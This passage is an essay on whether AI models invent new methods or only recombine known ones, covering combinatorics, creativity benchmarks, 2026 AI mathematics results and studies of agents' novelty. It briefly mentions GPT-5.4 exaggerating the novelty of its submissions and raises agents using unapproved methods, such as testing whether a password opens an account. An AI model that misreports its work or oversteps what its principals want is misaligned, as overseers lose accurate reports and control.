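### How many combinations nobody has written down

Suppose people have documented 1,000 tactics in some field and a plan uses five of them. If we ignore their order for now, there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996, divided by the 120 ways to order five tactics).

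Now suppose that a model's training text contains 10 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), and that it takes 100 tokens to describe how one set of tactics fits together. Even if the text contained only these descriptions and never repeated one, it could cover only 100 billion sets, or about 1.2% of the total.

| Tactics in the plan | Possible sets | Most that the text could describe |
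|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | All |
| 3 | 166 million | All |
| 4 | 41 billion | All |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 1.2% |
| 6 | 1,368 trillion | 0.007% |

The result depends heavily on the size of the plan. Claude's ticket upgrade combined two operations, and a large body of text could easily cover every combination of that size. If the order of the steps matters, as it did with the ticket, each set of five has 120 versions and the share drops to about 0.01%. But a passage that mentions ten tactics contains 252 different sets of five, so text full of lists could mention every set. The 1.2% applies only to passages that explain how five particular tactics work together.

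With those qualifications, the arithmetic shows that a system that only recombines documented tactics could keep producing plans that appear in no text, though it does not show that any existing model can make such a plan work.

### Whether models can combine skills in new ways

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), by Arora and Goyal, offered a reason to expect that language models could combine skills in ways absent from their training text. It treats understanding a short text as applying several skills at once, and assumes that texts mix skills at random. Under that assumption, a model that gets better at predicting text in general must also get better at using skills together. Most sets of skills never occur in the training text, so the improvement has to extend to sets the model has not seen. The number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles when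 developers make it ten times larger. Random mixing is a strong assumption, because real writers use some skills together far more often than others.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which Arora and Goyal co-wrote, tested this. It used a list of 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries or listings, such as metaphor and self-serving bias, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. A program picked some skills and a topic at random, and the model had to write a few sentences on the topic that used all the skills. Given duelling and four skills, GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, and that only an uneven battlefield could explain a loss. Yu and colleagues themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question.

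Most models of 2023 did poorly when asked to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of its correct five-skill answers, and most of its correct six-skill answers, used a mix of skills and topic that its training text did not contain. Counting the possible combinations was not enough to show this, because there are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, or 7.9 billion with the topics included, and a large training text could contain that many. OpenAI had not released the training text, so the estimate was indirect and relied on how rarely the skills and topics occur in ordinary writing.

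*Skill-Mix* is good evidence against the idea that models only repeat combinations they have seen, but much weaker evidence that they can invent, because the program chose the combination and the model only carried it out. Almost any handful of rhetorical devices will fit into a few sentences about sewing, whereas most combinations of chemical groups don't make a medicine. *CreativeBench* (2026) also suggests that the ability has limits. Models improved at combining ideas as they grew, but even the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, showed a slight decline at finding solutions away from the usual patterns.

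### Novelty against usefulness

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) built a test in which a combination could fail. They made an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links and trained small language models to memorise it. For each question, they gave a model two concepts and asked for a route between them that used certain labels and avoided others. These rules represented practical requirements, such as including a proper comparison or staying within budget.

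They scored a route's novelty as a weighted sum of its length and its surprise. Surprise is the average of −log(*p*) over the labels, where *p* is how common a label is in the network. A route's usefulness was zero if it broke any condition, and otherwise rose with the number of conditions. They multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score, so a novel route that broke a condition scored zero.

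The models' routes became less novel as Schapiro and colleagues added conditions. This happened in models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They think this may explain why language models' research ideas tend to be more novel than those of human researchers but less feasible. In one version of their abstract, they said the trade-off cast doubt on the long-term creative potential of current language models. In the January 2026 version, they are more careful and note that leading models have billions of parameters.

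The caution is justified, partly because the models were small. Also, whether a person or a machine is searching the network, each new condition rules out some routes, so the most novel route that remains can never be more novel than before. Varshney, a co-author, had already proved a general limit of this kind for combinational creativity, without reference to language models. The trade-off would show a weakness particular to language models only if they produced less novelty than people at the same level of usefulness, and this experiment didn't test people.

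The same pattern appears in the answers of a full language model. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between originality and usefulness on a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of things. More original answers tended to be less useful, but the correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so plenty of answers were both. The researchers then altered the model's weights to favour original answers. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15%, though an increase of that size could easily be due to chance.

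In later work, Schapiro and colleagues compared models with people on tasks that involved linking unrelated concepts. Nearly every model outscored the human participants, who were not specialists. But when asked to invent a concept, different models often gave it the same properties. Models seem to keep producing the same few combinations, even though trillions may be available.

### Most combinations are useless

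The best objection to this view is one the economist George Akerlof reportedly made at a seminar. Jones (2022) recounts in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that Paul Romer was explaining how many combinations of ideas are possible, and Akerlof asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. Nearly all of the 8.25 trillion sets of five tactics are surely bad combinations too. If so, the achievement in inventing something is picking a good combination, and the word "recombination" describes only the easy work of forming combinations.

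Jones's own model shows how hard picking becomes. Each combination has a random quality, and only the best one found so far gets used. After *K* trials, the chance that the next one beats the best is about 1 in *K*, so someone who has tried a million combinations blindly can expect to need about a million more to find a better one.

Blind search can work when success comes in small steps. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak had a computer wire simple logic circuits together at random and keep any circuit that met an item on a list of needs. Most combinations did nothing useful, but after about a quarter of a million steps the computer had built an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator, by reusing circuits that had met simpler needs. When they removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits never appeared.

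Human inventors don't search blindly. Youn and colleagues point out that random search would almost never produce the same combination twice, yet 40% of patents reuse an existing combination. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that to invent is to choose, but that most useless combinations never entered his mind, as if they had failed an earlier exam.

Akerlof's objection is therefore correct, but it applies to people as much as to models. The important question is whether a model has anything like Poincaré's earlier examiner. Goedecke doubted that models did when he first wrote about this. He accepted that systems built on GPT-4 had found some new results with the help of a program that checked their proposals. But he compared them to a random number generator attached to a test for prime numbers, which would find new primes though nobody would call it clever.

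The comparison depends on how often the guesses are right. About one in 23 numbers near ten billion is prime, so random guessing finds one quickly. Proofs of open problems are far rarer among possible arguments. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, presents arguments that came from an OpenAI model. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At about $200 a problem, the model can't have worked through trillions of combinations. It must have skipped nearly all the useless ones without writing them down.

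That price leaves out the cost of training, where the model presumably acquired its judgment through a very large number of graded attempts. It also covers only ten problems, and a model can judge mathematical arguments well without judging business plans well. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a more general limit, from the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl. 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. No machine will ever search them all, but one with good judgment doesn't need to, just as Poincaré didn't.

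### Why well-read models were slow to produce ideas

Goedecke's original question poses a problem for the view that invention is recombination. Human polymaths get ideas by connecting different fields. Language models know more fields than any polymath, so they should have been producing notable ideas from the start, but when he wrote they had produced hardly any. He considered two explanations. Perhaps ideas come from experiments, which models couldn't perform, though that wouldn't explain the lack of good mathematics. Or perhaps nobody had yet built the right software around the models to get ideas out of them.

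In mathematics, at least, models are no longer slow. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge with ten research-level questions that mathematicians picked because they were unlikely to be in any training data. AI models solved more than half within a week, with varying amounts of human help. Goedecke's later *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* describes a few mathematical results in 2024 and 2025 and many in 2026.

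The flood of discoveries did not need elaborate software. Goedecke reports that people get discoveries out of models with very simple prompts, such as asking for a breakthrough and checking in every few hours to tell the model to keep looking. That counts against his second explanation, and since mathematics needs no laboratory, the lack of experiments can't have been the main obstacle there either. It is more likely that models in 2023 had the breadth to generate combinations, as *Skill-Mix* showed, but were poor at recognising which ones were worth pursuing and at persisting with them. Mathematics would then be an early success because proofs are easy to check, both during training and afterwards. This explanation fits Weitzman's view that the bottleneck is in processing ideas, though nobody has tested it directly.

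The part of Goedecke's question about polymaths is still open. Polymaths notice, without being prompted, that two fields are relevant to each other. The results from First Proof and OpenAI's list can't show whether models do this too, because people had already posed the problems.

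## The view that models now invent new means

People who think that language models now invent new means rely mostly on evidence from mathematics and theoretical computer science, because an open problem has no earlier proof to copy. In these fields, specialists can usually tell whether a result is new, and a computer can check whether it is correct.

The usual tool for the second job is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program at its core checks every inference, so a proof that passes has no gaps, however long it is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians asked.

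These checks rule out retrieval of the whole proof. They don't show whether the proof has an essential new component or only combines known methods in a new way. Finding out requires understanding the argument and comparing its parts with the literature, which takes much longer.

### Search programs and the first discoveries

The first discoveries came from language models inside search programs. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which had a model write short programs, ran and scored them, and put the best ones back into the prompt for the model to improve. After about a million attempts, it found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, improved longer programs in the same way. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker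 Strassen's 1969 method.

Sceptics could credit the search with much of this, since the model only proposed changes and a scoring program selected which ones to keep. The problems also suited search, because a slightly larger set of points earns a slightly better score. A search program can't prove most conjectures through such small improvements, because a proof with one gap proves nothing.

Results of a different kind began to appear in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture.

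### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed them on his blog over the following weeks. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and the posts before it, Aaronson (2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems, with about three hours of computing each.

OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. The company sorted the papers into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

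*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Aaronson's rate of about 10% counts all 372. Even 6% is extraordinary for problems on which whole communities had spent years. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

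The model did not get these results by brute force. Aaronson says that OpenAI used some 10,000 agents for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each took between one and 20 million tokens. At 100 tokens per idea, that allows at most 200,000 ideas per problem, far too few for a blind search.

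Some of the proofs also avoid the method that earlier work would have suggested. One concerns the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough by building a network of 1,581 points that needs five. The obvious next step was to look for a larger network that needs six. The model instead proved a general theorem that any colouring, however irregular, can be replaced by a well-behaved one with the same number of colours, and then showed that no well-behaved colouring uses only five. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, found no earlier theorem of this kind. Since the 1980s, researchers had thought the two types of colouring might need different numbers of colours.

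Other proofs look much more like recombination. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a smooth shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over very long times. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative".

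Xie's survey used AI to read 38 of the best-known results and search the literature for each main idea. It graded many ideas as new but found no new foundational theory comparable to the great theories of modern mathematics. The whole release is therefore consistent with the view of Zahavy, who expects models to draw consequences from founding principles without originating any. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), the release also solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

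### What the Unique Games Conjecture states

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It is about systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, such as *x* − *y* = 3. The numbers wrap around as on a clock with *p* hours. The games are called "unique" because each equation allows only one value of *y* for each value of *x*.

If all the equations can hold at once, finding a solution is easy. You can give one unknown any value, work out its neighbours from the equations, then their neighbours, and so on. This method becomes unreliable when 1% of the equations are wrong and nobody knows which. A chain of 100 equations then has a 63% chance of including a wrong one, and every value after the mistake may be off.

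In the version of the conjecture that Dana Moshkovitz gives in an abstract on Aaronson's blog, for a large enough constant *p*, finding an assignment of values that satisfies even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of them. This means that a fast method for finding one would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

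The conjecture matters because it has consequences for many practical problems. Many of these have no known fast exact solution, but a technique called semidefinite programming finds good approximate ones. For example, when dividing a network into two parts with as many links between them as possible, the technique guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even a slightly better approximation is NP-hard for this problem and many others.

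### How the new code works

Researchers prove that a problem is hard by translating a problem already known to be hard into it. OpenAI's proof starts with 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It translates each 3SAT problem into a system of difference equations. If the 3SAT problem has a solution, at least 99% of the equations can hold together; otherwise at most 1% can, so anyone who could tell these two cases apart could solve 3SAT.

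Translations like this usually require the solution to be encoded as a long table, and each equation is used to check a few of its entries. The Hadamard code is a standard choice. It lists whether each possible selection of the message's bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, so the message 101 becomes 01011010. The tables for any two different messages differ in exactly half their positions, which makes cheating easier to detect.

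The difficulty is that a table that encodes a real solution has to pass almost all of the checks, while any other table has to fail almost all of them. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker version of the conjecture, in which only half of the equations can hold instead of 99%. That year, Barak, Kothari and Steurer suggested closing the gap with more complicated checks, but according to Xie they could not fit those checks into the rest of the proof.

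OpenAI's model kept the simpler kind of check and changed the noise, the small random disturbance that the check applies before comparing two entries. It placed the messages inside a much larger space of bit strings and added a decoder that turns any string in that space into a message. It then designed noise that rarely changes the decoder's output but often changes parities.

A majority vote roughly illustrates how both can be true. If a decoder returns the more common value among 101 random bits, flipping one bit at random changes its output only about 8% of the time, because the output changes only when the other 100 bits are evenly split. But the flip always changes the parity of all 101 bits. The noise therefore rarely affects an answer based on the majority, but an answer based on that parity fails the check.

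Majority voting isn't enough for the real proof, because noise also rarely changes a parity of only a few bits. In OpenAI's construction, any large enough collection of parities (measured by how many independent parities of the message it contains) has at least one that changes at least an eighth of the time. A cheating table that depends on many parities therefore fails. The theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra already covers the remaining tables.

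The model built the decoder from a small block that takes three numbers and returns the three products of pairs of them. The block uses a number system in which 1 + 1 = 0, so (*a* + *b*)² loses the extra term, 2*ab*, that normally stops products from behaving like sums. As a result, adding two points on the same straight line through the origin also adds their products. This is presumably what Moshkovitz's abstract means by a simple quadratic that behaves "like a linear". The full construction nests such blocks inside one another many times.

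### From alien craziness to a familiar name

Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release she texted him about the proof, and he published the texts. "It's not the long code, not the short code – some alien craziness", she wrote, referring to two codes often used in the field. By the end of October she had studied the proof with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and others, with help from GPT-6 Astra. She then announced a talk in which she described the proof's innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test".

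Part of the reason the alien idea later looked like two old ideas joined together is that she could by then read the paper. In her first texts she complained that it was so badly written that nobody could follow it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. Even an ordinary idea would seem alien if someone explained it that badly. She had already mentioned a "noise test" on the first night, and the later description added the connection to the Hadamard code.

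The short name also leaves out the hardest part. Specialists had known both the Hadamard code and noise tests for decades, and the conjecture had been open for 24 years. A specialist told to add a noise test to the Hadamard code would still have had to work out which noise to use, and that the decoder should work in a larger space. Xie found no matching construction in a literature search and graded the code as new. Xie calls such grades provisional, and they came from AI readings, but Moshkovitz also still called the code new after weeks of study.

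The proof combines known parts with a code that nobody had documented. According to Xie, the proof reuses results by Håstad, Khot, Minzer, Safra, Dinur, Steurer and others, and the new code makes them work together. Since the proof doesn't work without that code, it counts as an invention in the sense used here. A critic could break the code down further into products, lines and nesting, but would then have to treat human proofs the same way.

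A human proof from the same few weeks is a useful comparison. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September and rushed to publish a related result with two colleagues. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they posted 95 pages three days later, and their proof depended on a new error-correcting code. In *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the relevant construction starts from the Hadamard code too. Few people would deny that Minzer's team had invented something just because it built on an existing code. OpenAI's results were stronger, and the model is unlikely to have taken its idea from the preprint, since the rumours came first.

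Xie also reports that the model's initial prompt was about the limits of semidefinite programming, and that proving the Unique Games Conjecture came up as a step along the way. This is evidence against the claim that models can only answer the question they are given, but it is weak, because the link between the two questions has been well known since 2008 and the model could have found this subgoal in the literature.

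### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, AI models overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief about 3SAT itself. Trying every combination of *n* true-or-false values takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the best algorithm that people had found takes about 1.307ⁿ. The hypothesis held that researchers might lower the base further but could never eliminate exponential growth in *n*. Many computer scientists relied on it to show that other problems were hard.

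OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm from an internal model. Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). The exponent grows nearly as fast as *n*, but its ratio to *n* shrinks towards zero, which the hypothesis ruled out.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes the main idea of Anthropic's version, which works in levels. Each new level squares the size of the network the algorithm can handle and reduces each bit's contribution to the exponent of the running time by a constant factor. Because the size is squared each time, a network with *n* nodes needs only about log log *n* levels. These reductions bring the running time down to 2 raised to a multiple of *n* log log *n*/√log *n*.

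The algorithm has no practical use. For a million variables, log log *n* is about 4.3 and √log *n* is about 4.5 (with logarithms to base 2), so they almost cancel, leaving almost no saving. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates that no method of this type would beat the existing ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

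Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the refutation the same week on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests that the result depends mainly on a fairly small idea. Specialists had looked for faster 3SAT algorithms for decades without finding that idea, so the simpler proofs don't show that it was obvious. Simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, particularly if most people in the field believed the statement was false.

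Anthropic dates its model's discovery to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its own refutation. The two models may have reached the same theorem so close together because existing knowledge had brought it within reach. But simultaneous discoveries are common among people too, and historians don't usually conclude from them that nobody invented anything.

One way to test whether a proof contains a new component is to see whether someone can reuse that component elsewhere. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* adapts the recursion to count the assignments that satisfy exactly *j* conditions, for every *j*. Xie used a lemma about three-layer circuits, from one of the papers in OpenAI's October release, to derive a new bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers. If nobody had written down such a lemma before, it is an undocumented component,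 even if its proof is routine.

### The zeta function

One of October's most admired results, and possibly one of its least inventive, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line.

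In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude produced a partial result on the zeta function, and the number theorist James Maynard noted its limits and its debt to earlier work. OpenAI's October paper went much further than mathematicians had expected in the near future. It proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry clears an eighth of the critical strip on each side. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a sliver that narrows with height. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving Riemann's conjecture.

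On originality, however, Leech and colleagues repeat another verdict, "nothing much", with a question mark after it. They add that the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. Xie is a little more generous, grading the proof as a combination that leans towards new. The proof places the sum it needs to control inside a larger family of sums, then uses a theory from 1977 to convert that family into one for which good estimates already existed. Xie found no earlier use of that theory for this purpose.

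If this assessment is right, recombination was enough to produce a result that specialists regarded as out of reach. That supports the economists' view that combining known ideas has no obvious limit. It also means that a theorem's importance is poor evidence that its proof contains a new idea, so we can't measure invention by counting the famous problems on OpenAI's list. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis itself.

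### Exact goals and perfect checking

Someone could accept that models invent in mathematics and still doubt that agents invent anywhere else. A conjecture defines exactly what counts as success, and Lean can check a proof without anyone trusting the model that wrote it. An agent that has to improve customer satisfaction or keep a project on schedule has neither advantage.

Exact checking probably helped during training too, because it lets developers grade huge numbers of practice attempts automatically. Nobody can grade business plans that way, because finding out whether a plan worked may take years, and luck affects the outcome.

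It also limits the harm from failure. OpenAI's model failed on about nine problems in ten. In mathematics, a failed attempt wastes some computing time but does no other harm. An agent that tried unusual methods on a company's live accounts with the same success rate would do a lot of damage before it found one that worked. A low success rate is tolerable only when someone can discard the failures before they have any effect.

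The October release gives only limited evidence about how well the model does without a checker. More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof at first, so the model could evidently write long arguments that nobody had formally checked, but it is harder to tell which of those are right. A paper with partial progress on the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was withdrawn from the release because of a sign error, as Aaronson notes, and Lean would have caught the mistake.

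Exact goals don't guarantee that a model solves the problem people had in mind, either. One group of papers in the release shows that a moving fluid can carry out any computation. The Navier–Stokes equations allow an outside force to push the fluid. Xie explains that the model chose the motion it wanted and then defined the force as whatever makes the equations hold for that motion. This isn't cheating, because the model still had to show that the force was smooth and had the other required properties. But a reader of the title might expect the fluid to rely less on the outside force. Xie graded the idea as incremental and pointed out that some titles in the release leave out important restrictions. Like the airline ticket, the result met the stated requirement in a way some people would find disappointing.

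An agent trying to reach a goal in the world also needs a method it can carry out, and a new proof may not provide one. Several of the October proofs show that an object exists without giving an example. The proof of a new speed limit for matrix multiplication gives no usable algorithm, and the disproof of Hadwiger's conjecture, about colouring networks, gives no explicit network. Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

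This last limitation arises partly because mathematicians often ask only whether something exists. A model asked for a usable method might or might not find one. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices was a more modest result, but people could run it.

The objection is also weaker for agents that work with software, because computers provide many exact checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a password opens an account. AI has found weaknesses in cryptography, where it is usually clear whether an attack works. An agent with such checks can try an unfamiliar method, see at once whether it succeeded and try again, much as the mathematical models do. It can't check in the same way whether the people who set the task would have wanted it to use that method.

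## How often agents' work contains something new

The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that a model can invent, but they don't show how often agents do so in ordinary work. Four research groups studied this in 2026 using engineering and research tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving how a neural network learns. A computer can score every attempt at such a task, but there is no single right answer, so an agent can use a textbook method, combine several or devise its own. Three groups found that new methods were rare. The fourth found that some agents' solutions differed more from earlier human work than medal-winning human solutions did, but that this usually didn't make them better.

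### Counting new methods

In the summer of 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues gave seven leading models 36 tasks (*Beyond Final Scores*, 2026). Each task had a working but deliberately poor starting program, an expert's solution for comparison and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. A program scored the agent's final version from 0 to 1. Every model tried every task three times, and the researchers kept the best of the three, which left 252 solutions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted these into eight categories by main idea.

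The largest category was stacking established techniques, with 111 solutions (44.0%). One task was to speed up BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. Claude Opus 4.7 began with an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Over more than 20 further rounds, it added known techniques, such as storing the results of earlier queries, until it had about a dozen. GPT-5.5 built the same index with few additions, so its solution went into a separate category for replacing a naive method with a textbook one. Both solutions got a perfect score. Other categories covered solutions that only adjusted settings, or that searched for an answer and wrote it directly into the program.

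Only three solutions (1.2%) counted as novel approaches, and they came from three Chinese models that weren't at the top of the overall ranking. One of them, LongCat-2.0, had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored numbers. The standard method estimates which numbers affect the error most and flips bits there. LongCat instead found that the whole network depended on a few bits in the BatchNorm layers, which rescale signals as they pass through it.

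To predict the next frame of a video, Kimi K2.7-Code estimated how the parts of the picture were moving, shifted them accordingly and corrected the remaining error. GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares two numbers without using spare bits as scratch space. It split up the values and restored them using Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third is 1, and combined this with a standard way of writing logical functions.

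Li and colleagues concluded that none of the three had invented a new technical primitive, or basic building block. Each had noticed something about the task and used familiar components in a way the standard approach doesn't suggest. So Kimi's and GLM's solutions look like recombination. Kimi's may not even be very unusual, since video compression has relied for decades on shifting parts of the previous frame and storing a correction. LongCat's is harder to classify because, although bit flips and BatchNorm are both well documented, it depends on a fact about where this network is vulnerable, and perhaps nobody had written that down. Whether that fact counts as a new component depends, as with the airline ticket, on how much detail we use to describe the method.

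*ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly low rate in computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Four agents each wrote code for six design problems in three settings, for a total of 72 submissions. In the easiest setting, the agent could test its designs repeatedly in a ready-made simulator. In the next, it had the simulator's source code but had to set up its own experiments. In the hardest, it had no simulator.

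One of the 72 submissions contained a new mechanism. GPT-5.5, working without a simulator, designed a rule for choosing which data to evict from a full cache, the small, fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need soon. The baseline evicts whatever has gone unused for longest. GPT-5.5's rule scrambled several memory addresses and the current instruction's position into a pseudo-random number for each candidate, then evicted the candidate with the highest number. It also used rules of thumb about neighbouring addresses and busy parts of the cache. The design reached only 0.91 times the baseline's performance. Wang and colleagues explain that near-random eviction discards the information about recent use that makes the baseline work.

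Fifty-four of the 72 submissions came from smaller or cheaper models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.5 produced one new mechanism in 18 submissions, or about 6%, but one case is too few to estimate a rate from.

### Novelty without better results

Neither of these studies rewarded agents for originality. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked for it directly in *MLS-Bench*. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent has to produce a new version of one component of a machine-learning system, such as the rule that adjusts a network during training. The agent sees the full code of at least three strong human methods and has to improve on them.

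On this scale, the best human method on each measure scores 50. The human average is lower, at 42.6, because different methods win on different measures. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, but it beat the human average in optimisation (50.1 to 41.3) and robotics (45.6 to 41.7).

Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined components of the human methods available to them and presented the result as new. New components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why these components should help. GPT-5.4 produced the most structurally different ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty, while Claude Opus 4.6 relied more on careful tuning.

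The experts' comments on individual submissions suggest that original ideas often didn't improve results. In one task, agents had to improve how a model that predicts the movements of simulated bodies rescales its internal state. GPT-5.4 submitted the most unusual design, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried two ideas that the experts called reasonably novel, but none of the three produced consistent gains. Qwen 3.6 Plus combined two existing methods and got the clearest improvement. These are selected examples, and Lyu and colleagues don't report how many of the submissions contained something new.

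They also measured how much each submission's code overlapped with the code of the human methods. Submissions that resembled the stronger methods tended to score higher, and this pattern was statistically significant within each of the three lowest-ranked models. We would expect this if weaker models were copying. But overlap can also come from the template that every submission has to fit, or from an agent adding a good new idea to a strong human method. So overlap is weak evidence about whether a submission contained anything new.

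Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, compared agents with a much larger body of human work. They used ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions. For each agent attempt, software found the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 rated from 0 to 4 how far the agent's approach departed from all of them.

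Solutions by agents based on GPT-5 had an average rating of 1.42, nearly twice the 0.74 for human solutions that reached gold-medal level. Those by agents based on Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, scored about the same as the gold-medal solutions. A high rating could mean only that a solution was irrelevant, so the researchers also rated solutions that agents had written for a different competition. These averaged 2.39, which suggests that GPT-5's solutions were far from arbitrary.

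GPT-5 reached medal level in 17 of its 80 runs (21.25%). Kaggle gives medals to roughly the top tenth of teams in its large competitions, so this is a respectable result, but it is much lower than the novelty ratings might suggest. Among the human medallists, gold solutions were more novel on average than silver ones (0.52), and silver more than bronze (0.29). Within the agents' runs, Bhushan and colleagues found no reliable link between trying something different from earlier attempts and scoring better.

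In one run, GPT-5 had to identify diseases from photographs of cassava leaves. It began conventionally, and by its fourth attempt it had an approach that earned the maximum novelty rating. It kept refining that approach, but its accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row. This was typical of the 92 attempts with high novelty and poor performance. In 87% of them, the agent went on refining the same approach. The median improvement was zero.

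The small models trained by Schapiro and colleagues showed a similar tension between novelty and usefulness, but the agents seem to have had it partly because they were bad at telling which of their unusual ideas were worth keeping. Wang and colleagues measured this ability more directly. Across their 20 design challenges, the four agents produced 56 workable designs in 80 attempts without a simulator. Thirty-one of these performed worse than the baseline, and in 19 cases the agent had predicted an improvement.

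### Who decides what is new

The four studies used different judges and compared the agents' work with different records.

| Study | Who judged novelty | What they compared the work with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, with people checking the solutions it called novel | Standard techniques for the task | 3 of 252 solutions novel |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Known designs | 1 of 72 submissions novel |
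| Lyu and colleagues | Human experts | The human methods shown to the agent, and the experts' own knowledge | New components rare, with no count |
| Bhushan and colleagues | GPT-5 | Public Kaggle solutions to the same problem | 1.42 out of 4 for GPT-5, against 0.74 for gold medallists |

The results seem to conflict largely because the studies judged novelty against different records. A method from a famous research paper could count as novel in the Kaggle study if nobody had posted it for that competition, but not in the study of 252 solutions if a competent practitioner would recognise it as a known technique. Neither record covers everything people have written, so neither study can establish that a method was unprecedented.

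The comparison with gold medallists probably favours the agents. The human solutions dated from after each competition had closed, when anyone could read what had worked, so it made sense to stay close to earlier solutions. In two of the ten competitions, the gold-medal solutions had an average novelty of exactly zero. The comparison disadvantaged the agents in one respect, because the researchers compared each human solution only with earlier ones but compared the agents' solutions with the whole collection.

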